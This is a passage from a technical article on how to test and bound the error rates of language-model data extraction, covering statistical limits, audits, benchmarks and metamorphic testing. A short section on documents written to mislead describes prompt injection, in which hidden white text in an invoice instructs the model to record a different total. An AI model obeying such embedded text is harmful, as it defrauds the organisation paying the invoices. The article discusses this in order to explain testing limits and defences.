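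If no estimate is available, the team can count documents instead of fields. With 500 error-free documents, at most 0.6% of records contain an error, at 95% confidence. The field error rate is never higher than the record error rate, so the same limit applies to it. This limit, shown in the last row of the table, holds however strongly the fields within a document are correlated.

The documents must still be independent of each other, and often they aren't. Qiu's maths results show the effect of shared templates. The score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw to the next when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from only ten. With ten templates, the 95% error bars contained the true score only 51% of the time.

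Invoices have templates too. Suppose 500 invoices come from ten suppliers, 50 from each. If the correlation between invoices from the same supplier is 0.037, the 500 give about as much information as 178 independent invoices, but if it is 0.74, they give only about as much as 13. In the second case, adding invoices from new suppliers would help, while adding more from the same ten would make little difference.

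### Limits for many fields at once

A team may want a separate limit on the error rate for each field, since a wrong payment amount can do more harm than a wrong postcode. After 1,000 independent records without errors, the limit for each field alone is 0.30%. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low. With 20 fields, the chance that at least one limit is too low could be as high as 64% if the fields were independent.

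To keep the overall risk at 5%, the team can divide it equally and allow each field a risk of 0.25%. Each limit then becomes 1 − 0.0025^(1/n), or about 6/n. For 1,000 clean records that is 0.60% per field, twice the limit for one field considered alone. The method works even when errors in different fields are correlated, because the chance that at least one limit fails is at most the sum of the separate chances. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use it to certify several document filters together.

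For k fields, the limit for each is roughly ln(k/0.05)/n. This grows slowly with k, reaching about 7.6/n for 100 fields. The 5% doesn't have to be split equally. A team could give half of it to the payment amount and divide the rest equally among the other 19 fields. With 1,000 error-free records, the limit would be 0.37% for the amount and 0.66% for each of the others.

If every record is completely correct, the team can avoid this drawback, because the 0.30% limit on wrong records then covers all 20 fields at once.

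Separate limits are useful when errors are concentrated in one field. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 records have a wrong address and everything else is correct. The limit on wrong records is about 4%, but the field-by-field method gives a limit of 0.60% for the age and for every other error-free field. The team has to choose a method before it sees the results, because picking the lower limit afterwards would raise the risk of error above 5%.

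## Why a large test suite still leaves doubt

Even if the arithmetic is right, a limit of 0.30% holds only for texts like those in the test suite, processed by the same model with the same prompt. Live systems differ from these conditions in several ways, and a test run without errors doesn't reveal most of them.

### Rare groups

Suppose 1% of the people in a register have double-barrelled surnames such as Lindqvist-Okafor, and the system gets half of those names wrong but everything else right. It then gets 0.5% of records wrong, so 300 random tests will all pass about 22% of the time. A sample of that size contains three double-barrelled names on average, and about one sample in twenty contains none.

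The upper limit on the error rate after such a run, 0.99%, is correct, since the true rate is 0.5%. But it applies to the average over the whole register, and Maria Lindqvist-Okafor's record has an even chance of being wrong. The limit for one group is the overall limit divided by the group's share of the records. After 1,000 clean tests, a group that makes up 1% of records could still have an error rate of 30%. Lowering that group's limit to 1% by random sampling would take about 30,000 clean tests.

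Sampling double-barrelled names directly takes far fewer cases. To put a 1% limit on their error rate, a tester needs 299 cases with no errors, drawn at random from such names. A short program can pick out texts with hyphenated surnames, though it will miss people who write their two surnames without a hyphen. The number of cases grows with the number of groups. Name suffixes, day-first dates and households with a shared surname would each need another 299, and nobody can list in advance every group that will cause trouble.

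Differences between groups can be large in real systems. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that uses a language model to extract patients' social circumstances from clinical notes at an urban medical centre. Human experts annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with the experts in 88% of them, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category. It was only 68% for patients' contacts, a category that covers names, phone numbers and relations, much like the details the housing office asks for. Agreement was lowest on whether a patient was high priority, which is partly a matter of judgement, so some of those disagreements may not be errors.

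The model matched the experts on the date when a patient last used drugs in all 81 notes. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 3.6%, or 7.5% after adjusting for this being the best of 28 categories.

### Hand-picked cases

Many teams choose difficult cases on purpose. Zhou and colleagues cite practical guides that recommend suites of 10 to 50 cases covering known weaknesses and unusual inputs. Such a suite finds faults quickly. Testing five double-barrelled names would expose the fault in the register 97% of the time, while testing 300 random records would expose it less than 80% of the time.

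However, the failure rate on hand-picked cases is not an estimate of the live error rate. If five of 50 awkward notices come out wrong, the live rate might be 0.1% or 20%, depending on how often such notices arrive. A team can calculate the live rate only if it knows each group's share of the live texts and has sampled at random within each group. For the register, an error rate of 50% on 1% of the texts and 0% on the other 99% gives an overall rate of 0.5%.

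Texts written for the test have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues point out that if testers have no live data and generate their own cases, the result applies to the generator's version of the population. A model asked to write 1,000 housing notices may produce few misprints and hardly any double-barrelled names.

### An audit that goes looking for failures

Testers often choose each case based on earlier results and stop when they have seen enough. This breaks the rule that the number of tests must be fixed in advance. Zhou and colleagues asked what a tester can still conclude, and set up two competing hypotheses.

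A failing group is one that makes up at least a chosen share of the cases and in which the system's accuracy is below a chosen threshold. The *model's hypothesis* is that no such group exists. The *auditor's hypothesis* is that the auditor's way of choosing cases will lead to one within a set budget. Strong evidence against the model's hypothesis means that a failing group exists. The system passes this particular audit if there is strong evidence against the auditor's hypothesis.

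The test works like a series of bets. Take a threshold of 83%, which Zhou and colleagues used for the clinical notes, and an auditor who suspects that accuracy in one category is only 58%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.42/0.17, or about 2.47, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.58/0.83, or about 0.70. If the true accuracy is 83%, gains and losses cancel on average:

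0.17 × (0.42/0.17) + 0.83 × (0.58/0.83) = 1

If the accuracy is higher, the auditor loses on average. A stake that doesn't grow on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an auditor whose stake reaches 20 can stop and reject the model's hypothesis. If the true accuracy is 58%, the stake takes roughly 20 cases to get there.

In the clinical notes, 11 of the 28 categories fell below the threshold. The auditor, a program, started with 20 random cases and then used the wording of each note and question to predict where the model was likely to be wrong. It learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The best version of the test detected the problem more often and with fewer notes than every alternative except an auditor that was given the weak categories from the start.

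Passing an audit is much weaker evidence than failing one. In a simulation with science questions, Zhou and colleagues gave a system low accuracy in chemistry. Auditors with a fixed plan, such as sampling equally from every subject and level, frequently passed it. The statistics were correct, because those auditors had a poor strategy for finding the fault. A pass shows that the system has no failing group only if the auditor's strategy is certain to eventually find any such group, and even then only as the budget grows without limit.

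The result also depends on the minimum group size, which Zhou and colleagues set at 5% of cases. Double-barrelled names make up only 1%, so they would be too rare to count as a group. If they were combined with enough other records to reach 5%, the combined group would still show 90% accuracy, and the register would rightly pass.

### Reusing a test suite

When a test fails, a team usually changes the prompt and runs the suite again. Suppose the suite contains three double-barrelled names, one comes out wrong, and the team adds that name to the prompt as an example. The suite now passes, but the team has learned only that the model can handle those three names.

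The change may also have caused errors elsewhere. An instruction to keep double surnames together could lead the model to join the surnames of two people listed next to each other. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made the same point about ordinary software. They saw no limit to the harm a bad fix could do to a program, and thought only a long run without failures could give confidence in a fix. They cite evidence that the reliability of some large systems levelled off after many fixes, by which point the next fix was as likely to do harm as good.

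Old test cases are worth keeping because they show whether a known fault has returned. But each new upper limit needs fresh texts, so a team that expects to certify five versions should set aside five separate samples at the start.

### Changes after the test

A system's error rate can rise when its inputs change, even if the system stays the same. In the register example, the error rate rises from 0.5% to 5% if the housing office takes over a district where 10% of residents have double-barrelled names. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability depends on the environment it works in, and they knew of no method for predicting its reliability in one environment from tests in another.

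The system itself also changes when someone edits the prompt or the supplier replaces the model behind an online service. A team can rerun its stored texts to compare the old and new versions, which is a good way to catch a sudden drop in quality. But if the stored texts are two years old, the comparison won't cover forms and layouts that have come into use since.

Software can monitor incoming texts for such changes, but the designer has to decide what it should measure. A monitor that counts day-first dates will detect a change in date order quickly but miss most other changes, while a broad measure of similarity covers more kinds of change but reacts more slowly. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that keep updating an estimate of what has changed and test each estimate by comparing the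 next text with a set collected before the change. In experiments, sets of only 30 texts were enough to control false alarms. On three real datasets, one of them from an AI tool that drafts clinical notes, these monitors detected changes sooner than fixed monitors with the same false-alarm rate. An alarm shows that the texts have changed, but the team still has to check whether the error rate has changed too.

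### Different answers to the same text

Software that runs a language model often picks each token partly by chance, so the same notice can produce a correct record on one run and a wrong one on the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models gave 96% to 98% correct answers on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

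That figure reflects both repetition and changes to the question, so it doesn't show the effect of repetition alone. The questions were also harder for models than a typical notice would be. Each family started from a question that at least one model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

The upper limit remains valid despite random variation if the live system processes each text once, with the same settings as in the test. The limit then allows for bad luck in the choice of both tokens and texts. If the live system processes the same text repeatedly, the chance of at least one error is higher than for a single run. For example, if an office extracts the same notice afresh every month and each run independently has a 1% chance of an error, the chance of at least one wrong record in a year is 11%.

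Running the same texts again is also no substitute for testing more texts. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, note that answers to the same prompt share its content and often contain the same mistakes. They imagine a model that gives 80% correct answers and confuses minutes with hours in the rest. Asking it the same question ten times would probably produce the same mistake ten times. A team that runs 100 texts ten times each without an error should therefore claim an upper limit of 2.95% on the error rate, based on 100 tests, not the 0.30% that 1,000 separate texts would justify.

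### Documents written to mislead

The statistical limit also assumes that nobody writes the live texts to exploit the system's weaknesses, but a supplier who wants a larger payment might. The model receives its instructions and the source text in a single prompt, so it may treat a sentence in an invoice as an instruction, for example to record a different total. White text on a white page would hide that sentence from a human reviewer. There was no bad intent when PoliLoom took a birth year from a hidden description, but the case shows that a model can use text that people don't see.

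Randomly chosen tests seldom include malicious documents. If one in 100,000 documents in real use is malicious, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one. The past rate is also a poor guide to the future rate, because someone who finds a trick that works can use it in every later invoice.

A team can write its own hostile documents, but a clean result covers only the kinds of trick the team tried. Kaur's 1% limit after 299 hostile tests may therefore not hold against a more inventive attacker.

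### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers of safety-critical software faced the limits of testing long before language models existed. Civil aviation required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

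Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a prior meant to represent complete ignorance. After a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If all we know about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will get through another period of the same length is one half. The calculation for records is almost the same. After 1,000 clean records, and with no other information, the chance of processing all 76,000 Veterans Affairs contracts without an error would be about 1.3%.

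Fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers corrected it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total test time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Common faults tend to show up early, which leaves rare ones for later tests, and removing a rare fault improves reliability only slightly.

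Unlike flight control tests, extraction tests needn't run in real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to reach the aviation standard, if each test took a tenth of a second. They added that someone must check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. In extraction, this check takes the most time because a person has to read the source text. The table assumes one minute per record and 1,800 working hours in a year.

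| 95% upper limit on wrong records | Clean records needed | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | nearly 3 working years |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | about 28 working years |

The people checking the records make mistakes too. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument and found that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. The main doubts were now whether the test software worked properly and reliably distinguished right results from wrong ones. If checkers overlook even a small share of the wrong values, a clean result from three million records would not support the limit in the last row.

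### What other evidence can add

Many uses of extraction don't need the error limits in the lower rows of the table. An error rate of 0.1% may be acceptable for a mailing list, and one person can check enough records to support that limit in little more than a week.

Where an error would be serious, Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the wider system so that the software needn't be extremely reliable. They cited British guidelines for nuclear power stations, under which designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reduction in risk. The equivalent for invoices would be to hold every large payment until a clerk has compared the amount with the invoice.

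Two safeguards may fail on the same cases, so multiplying their error rates can understate how often both fail. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 separately written versions of a program, each run on a million inputs. The average failure rate was 0.07%. If failures were independent, two versions with that rate would both fail on about one input in two million, but the versions failed together much more often than that. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being hard for everyone. For example, a smudged total on an invoice could mislead the model, a second model and a clerk.

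A supplier's track record can also provide weak evidence. If the supplier's last ten systems all met their reliability target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet it is 11/12, or about 92%, by a standard formula. This assumes the new system is comparable with the old ones. A long test without errors would strengthen the case, but Littlewood and Strigini calculated that the two kinds of evidence together fall far short of what aviation requires.

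They did not conclude that testing is useless, and in 2011 they objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed limit for all systems, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The reliability a team can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for tests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

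### Why formal proof is unavailable

A mathematical proof would cover every possible input, including those missing from the test suite. AI systems have helped produce computer-checked proofs of very hard results, such as one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. But those results have exact formal statements, and there is no such statement of "the record agrees with the notice".

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its environment, and the description may not match the real world. For extracting ages, the description would have to define what every possible sentence implies about every person's age, including "47" after a name, "turned 48 last week", "two years older than her sister", and misprints. Anyone who could write such a definition could turn it into a program that extracts ages and would not need a language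 model.

A developer could prove some properties of the ordinary software around the model, such as that the parser never alters a value, or that the system rejects any age that doesn't appear as a number in the source text. The second guarantee would rule out an age of 74 for Maria, but not the swap of Daniel's and Marta's ages.

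## Benchmarks with known correct values

Although nobody can prove that an extraction system copies every value correctly, researchers can check its output against gold values. A *benchmark* is a published test suite that lets different teams test models on the same texts with the same scoring rule. In extraction benchmarks published between December 2025 and August 2026, error rates ranged from about 2% of fields to more than 95%. Much of that range comes from differences in the tasks and scoring rules.

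### Valid records with wrong values

Singh and colleagues released the Structured Output Benchmark in April 2026. Each test case has a text, a question, a schema and a gold record. The texts come from Wikipedia, PDF documents and meetings. The models receive everything as text, without page images or recordings. Only 26 of the 209 PDF documents are old scans.

The main score is *exact value accuracy*, the share of gold values that the model reproduces exactly and in the right place. Cases with complicated schemas count for more. Singh and colleagues tested 21 models, 20 of them on the meetings:

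| Source text | Cases | Best exact value accuracy | Most records fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 5,000 | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 52.6% |
| PDF documents | 209 | 67.2% (Gemma-4-31B) | 13.0% |
| Meeting transcripts | 115 | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | under 1% |

Format was a much smaller problem than wrong values. GPT-5.4's Wikipedia records fitted the schema 99.97% of the time, while the model got 82.5% of the values right. The researchers' company offers Interfaze-Beta, which ranked sixth overall among the 21 models.

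### What the strict score counts as wrong

Not all of the 17% of values that GLM-4.7 got wrong on Wikipedia passages are silent value changes, because the scoring rule also rejects differences in wording and list order. It rejects "First of December" where the gold value is "December 1st", as well as "United States" for "American". It compares lists position by position, so if the gold list is Maria, Daniel, Marta and a model returns Daniel, Maria, Marta, two of the three names count as wrong.

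An extra list item can lower the score even more. For Wikipedia passages, the scoring software compares the output's fields and list positions with those of the gold record using *F1*, a score that falls when items are missing or extra. If F1 is below 95%, every value in the record counts as wrong. With eight gold values and one extra, F1 is 2 × 8 / (8 + 9), or 94%, so the extra item makes all eight correct values count as wrong.

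A record that doesn't fit the schema also scores zero, although that failure isn't silent. This rule largely decided the ranking on PDF documents. Gemma-4-31B scored 67.2% and GLM-4.7 scored 57.5%, mainly because 99.5% of Gemma-4-31B's records were valid, compared with 84.9% of GLM-4.7's. Within valid records, both models got about 68% of the values right.

Many of the questions need more than copying. In one case, a passage describes Hal Ashby as an American film director, another describes Ciro Ippolito as an Italian one, and the question is whether they have the same nationality. A model that answers wrongly has failed to combine the two passages, which is a different error from miscopying 47 as 74. The schema for this case also requires a free-text field called "reasoning", where two good answers would seldom match word for word.

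Answering questions about the meeting transcripts, which average about 7,400 tokens, is even less like simple copying. One question is which tasks were assigned in the meeting. The gold answer includes "Write baseline for prototype", which reads like a summary, and an equally good summary in different words would score zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on transcripts rises from 23.7% to 46.4% when answers get partial credit for shared words.

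Singh and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. They argue that companies usually run extraction this way and that the answers are already in the text. This argument is reasonable for an invoice, but weaker for a question that requires combining two passages.

Some of the mismatches are real errors. One model shortened "ISITEK Project" to "ISITEK", and another replaced "around 30 minutes" with "A bit more than real time". Singh and colleagues list four real errors and three mismatches of form. They chose these as illustrations, so the list can't be used to estimate what share of the 17% are real errors.

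### Failures that anyone would notice

A benchmark score can also be low because the models produce no usable record. For *ExtractBench* (February 2026), Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues ran six models on 35 PDF documents: credit agreements, research papers, résumés, sports results and company reports to the US financial regulator. The schema sets a scoring rule for each field. Identifiers must match exactly, some amounts may differ slightly, and a judge model decides whether free text has the same meaning. If the output isn't valid, all its fields fail.

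The pass rate was 4.6% of fields (844 of 18,516). Singh and colleagues cite this figure without mentioning that invalid output counts as zero. The company reports had a schema of 369 fields, and none of the 42 attempts to fill it produced a valid record. Those attempts account for 84% of the fields scored, and without them the pass rate is 28.0%. Among valid records alone it is 72.9%, which is probably too high because the models tended to produce valid output for the easier documents.

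Some of the invalid outputs were empty, some broke off in the middle, and others had a stray comma that made the JSON unreadable. Both Claude models could not process any of the ten credit agreements because of a 100-page limit on PDF files. A team would quickly notice any of these failures, so the very poor results on the 369-field schema don't show whether models silently change values.

The credit agreements are better evidence, because the other four models returned valid records for all ten. The agreements average 137 pages, and the schema has 13 fields. Across these four models, 439 of the 520 fields passed, so about 16% failed even though the records had no format errors.

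On sports results, 27 of 30 records were valid, but only 12.5% of fields passed. Ferguson and colleagues explain that the scoring penalises differences in the structure of nested lists of athletes even when most of the values are right. The looser rules can instead accept wrong values. Fields that allow approximate spelling require only 80% similarity, so "Lindquist" would pass for "Lindqvist".

### Better format, more wrong values

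Enforcing the schema shifted DeepSeek-R1's errors from format to content, and the totals for all the models Tenckhoff and colleagues tested show the same shift. Their benchmark, published in February 2026, has 995 emails of five kinds, including sick-leave requests and equipment loans. GPT-4o generated each gold record and then wrote an email based on it, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They tested 22 open models, plus GPT-4o for comparison, using five methods of specifying the format. The table compares the two best of these methods and includes totals for all models.

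| Result | Schema in the prompt only | Schema in the prompt and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct records | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Failed outputs | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |

Part of the increase in the last row comes from outputs that used to fail outright and so had no values to score. They now have several values, some of them wrong. This can't explain why GPT-4o's faulty records rose from 473 to 555 of 995, because GPT-4o hardly ever failed outright.

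Some records scored as faulty would not harm a user. A record counts as fully correct only if it matches the gold record exactly, but the support-ticket schema includes a field for "a detailed description of the IT issue", which a model can fill correctly in many ways.

Enforcement had mixed effects in the other benchmarks. Singh and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on values. When Ferguson and colleagues used the providers' own enforcement, valid records fell from 51% to 37%, partly because all three providers rejected the résumé schema as too complex. GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, but Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 84.6% to 88.5%. A team therefore has to compare results with and without enforcement on its own documents, and count wrong values separately from failed outputs.

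### How errors spread over records

*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) reports field accuracy and record accuracy for five models on four datasets. Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, which develops software for detecting extraction errors. They published the accuracy figures in December 2025 and the paper in March 2026.

Three of the datasets test extraction from text: financial news, messages containing personal data, and insurance claims. The fourth consists of data tables and mostly tests counting and calculation. The table gives GPT-5's results on the first three. The expected record accuracy assumes that errors occur independently.

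| Dataset | Fields | Field accuracy | Expected record accuracy | Actual record accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 7 | 94.9% | 69% | 70% |
| Personal data | 56 | 97.9% | 30% | 46% |
| Insurance claims | 4 | 76.7% | 35% | 30% |

On personal data, 2.1% of the 56 fields per record were wrong, or about 1.2 errors per record on average. If the errors were independent, about 30% of the records would be fully correct (0.979⁵⁶ ≈ 0.305), but 46% were, so the errors cluster in certain records. The 54% of records that contain an error average about 2.2 errors each.

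The schema may cause some of this clustering. It has separate fields for currency, currency code, currency name and currency symbol, and for IP, IPv4 and IPv6 addresses. If a model puts "ISK" in the currency field, which should be empty, instead of the currency code field, that one mistake makes both fields wrong.

The clustering helps little, because more than half of the records still need a correction. If every faulty record had been wrong in all 56 fields, record accuracy would have been 97.9%. The actual 46% is far closer to the figure for independent errors. On financial news, record accuracy is almost exactly what independent errors would produce, and on insurance claims it is slightly lower. So a team can't reliably work out record accuracy from field accuracy and has to count correct records directly.

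The 97.9% also looks better than it is, because most of the 56 fields are empty in any one message. A published example, a receipt for a course fee, has values in only four fields: the amount, the company, the card number and the currency code. A program that left every field empty would score 52 out of 56 on that message, or 93%. Accuracy on the fields that have a value would be more informative, but the published figure covers all fields.

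In the insurance dataset, "field" has a different meaning. Each of the four fields is a block of several values, such as everything about the policy, and one wrong value makes the whole block count as wrong, which helps explain why field accuracy is only 76.7%. The dataset is also small. All the reported scores are consistent with a total of 30 claims, so the difference between 35% and 30% is one or two claims.

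Scores can be much higher on a narrow task. *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs* (May 2026) describes a model trained specifically to read reports of heart scans. The paper gives the model's field accuracy as 99.65%, but only 89.55% of reports were fully correct.

### Newer models

Most of these scores are for models from 2025 and early 2026. Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard*, an undated page, extends Singh and colleagues' results to 29 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the best score on Wikipedia passages from 83.0% to 84.5%, but the best scores on PDF documents and transcripts didn't change. This small gain suggests that differences in wording and other features of the scoring may now lower the scores as much as the models' mistakes do.

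Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, ran newer models on a corrected version of the insurance claims. These are their August 2026 figures, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Field-level F1 | Claims fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 96.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.6% | 42.7% |
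| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.2% | 61.7% |

In December 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got 30% of the claims fully right. The newer models did better, but the dataset had also been corrected, which may explain some of the improvement. More reasoning seems to have helped GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.4 scored 34.0% with or without it. Petrov and colleagues sell a memory system for AI applications, and its best version came first with 62.7%. It led Gemini 3.1 Pro by one percentage point, well within the variation between runs.

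*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, July 2026) describes a different benchmark with the same name as Ferguson and colleagues'. It has 370 business documents and a more lenient scoring rule, which ignores the order of records in a list, converts dates to a common format and gives credit for fields correctly left empty. LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, a product of the researchers' own company, scored 95.6%, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 93.6%.

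Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages but 27.9% on those of more than 50. General-purpose models often stopped before the end of a long list. Checking that the output is valid JSON does not catch this error, because a list with only 200 of its 900 rows is still valid. These results do not cover the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better, particularly on long lists.

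### Errors in the gold values

All these scores depend on the gold values being right. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, found faulty gold values in every public benchmark they examined. They have a commercial interest in the subject, but readers can check their examples. One message in the older version of the personal-data set mentions "the examination date, 18/01/1960", but the gold record lists this as a date of birth. A model that correctly recorded it as an ordinary date would lose credit for two fields, the date and the date of birth. In a set of lease contracts, one gold value for the end date is a duration, "five years".

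Goh and Mueller built their own benchmark by correcting two older datasets and writing two new ones. Some of its gold values are still debatable. In one message, a seminar "has been moved NE Northeast". The gold value for the direction is "Northeast", so GPT-4.1-mini was marked wrong for copying "NE Northeast". In an insurance claim, a policy starts on 25 September 2024 and is "valid for 1 year". The gold expiry date is 25 September 2025, but a careful reader could argue for the 24th.

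Faulty gold values limit how precisely a benchmark can measure an error rate. Let g be the share of gold values that are wrong, m the measured error rate and e the true one. The scoring can go wrong only where the gold value is wrong, so m and e can differ by at most g:

m − g ≤ e ≤ m + g

With g = 3% and m = 1%, the true error rate could be anything from zero to 4%.

Singh and colleagues checked five random samples of 100 Wikipedia cases and estimated that about 3% of cases still contained an error after review. They corrected the errors they found, but the unchecked cases presumably have a similar error rate. On 1,000 such cases, a perfect system would appear to make about 30 mistakes. These errors matter little when the best model gets only half the records fully right, but they rule out using the benchmark to show that a system's error rate is below 0.1%.

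The opposite mistake, in which a wrong value matches a wrong gold value, is more likely when models help produce the gold values. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the 21 models tested, drafted gold records for the Wikipedia cases and reviewed the gold records from all three sources. This may have given it an advantage under a rule that rewards exact wording, even though people made the final decisions about the gold records.

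For many of their real documents, Zhang and colleagues accept a value as gold when several extraction systems agree on it, and a person settles only the disagreements. They use systems from different model families to make shared mistakes less likely. But if all the systems make the same mistake, the wrong value becomes the gold value, and a system that reads the document correctly loses credit. Ferguson and colleagues had three people annotate their documents, which took 67.9 hours, but do not report how often the annotators agreed.

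A team building its own test suite can have someone reread the source text wherever the output and the gold value differ. This removes false alarms, but it misses wrong values that match wrong gold values. To find those, the person also has to reread a random sample of the cases where the two match.

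## Experiments that alter the text or plant errors in the record

Testers can avoid most of the reading needed to produce gold values by making changes whose correct result they already know. They can alter a source text and see whether the extracted record changes to match, or put wrong values into finished records and see whether the person or program checking those records detects the errors.

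### Changing one value in the text

Suppose a tester changes Maria's age in the housing notice from 47 to 46 and runs the extraction again. Her recorded age should now be 46, and every other field should stay the same. The tester can check this without knowing the correct value of any other field. A program compares the two records, and a person reads only the notices where the records don't differ as expected.

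Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. According to *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026), which applies it to document-processing services, the method addresses the problem of having no correct output to compare with. The tester instead relies on a *metamorphic relation*, a rule for how the output should respond to a given change in the input. The notice allows several:

| Edit to the notice | Expected change in the record |
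|---|---|
| Maria's age becomes 46 | Her age becomes 46 |
| Maria's age becomes 74 | Her age becomes 74 |
| "Lindqvist" becomes "Lindqvyst" | Only her surname changes |
| Maria and Marta exchange ages | Maria is 41 and Marta is 47 |
| Daniel and Marta exchange ages | Daniel is 41 and Marta is 14 |
| "3 April" becomes "3 May" | The moving-in date changes for all three people |
| Marta comes before Daniel | No value changes |

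Some of these edits make the notice implausible. A woman of 74 seldom has a son of 14, and a woman of 47 can't have a son of 41. If the model records the old ages, it is favouring plausible values over the written ones. Changing Maria's age to 46, or swapping the two sisters' ages, keeps the household plausible and so tests copying alone.

The method misses errors that the model repeats after the edit. If the model drops "Jr." from Daniel's name both times, the two records agree and the test passes. Only the edited field has a known correct value, so the test checks whether the other fields are stable, not whether they are correct.

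*LLMORPH* (2026), which describes a tool for such tests, notes that testers can use far more texts because the texts need no gold values. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports that the tool's developers collected 191 metamorphic relations from 1,024 papers and ran 36 of them in about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists relation extraction, which includes working out who is whose sister, as one of the four tasks. The developers often found it hard to decide whether two differently worded outputs meant the same thing. Ages and dates are easier because a program can compare them exactly.

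### Making a fair edit

A careless edit produces false alarms. If the tester changes Maria's surname, "Okafor," but not Daniel's, the notice no longer suggests that they share a name. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) gives a procedure for avoiding such mistakes. A program finds the name or number to change, picks a replacement of the same type and similar length, replaces every mention and then checks the result.

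Longer texts need more rules to stay consistent when altered. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) altered the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles. If an article listed fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. Dates had to stay in order, and a new place name needed a matching word for its inhabitants. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the rules, questions and answers, but people had to correct almost half of the question-answer pairs. The work took about two hours per article.

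Finding the value to change is itself an extraction task. In *DeVisE* (2025), researchers changed one detail at a time in a set of clinical notes, such as a patient's age or heart rate. They took ages from the hospital's database and found no errors in the replacements. For vital signs, they used a language model to find the values in the notes, and about 5% were wrong before people corrected them.

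The tester also needs a control, because a model's output can change for reasons unrelated to the edit. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested a model on 919 medical exam questions. Changing the patient's gender changed the model's answer in roughly 15% of cases, but rewording a single sentence changed it about as often, so the 15% alone doesn't show bias. For the housing notice, a good control is to run the unedited text twice. If Daniel's surname differs between those two runs in 2% of notices, then a 2% difference in his surname after an edit to Maria's age doesn't show that the edit caused it.

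### Remembered values against written ones

A model may have learned a figure about a company or politician during training that differs from the one in the text it is given. This matters for a tool such as PoliLoom, which extracts politicians' birth dates, but less for a value such as Maria's age, which no model is likely to have learned.

Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, replaced the figures needed to answer 99 questions about company filings and gave the new figures to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models gave the right answer and cited the right evidence 99.7% of the time. In a harder version, the original figures also appeared, labelled as belonging to another year, unit or part of the company. Accuracy was 99.5%, or about three failures in 594 answers.

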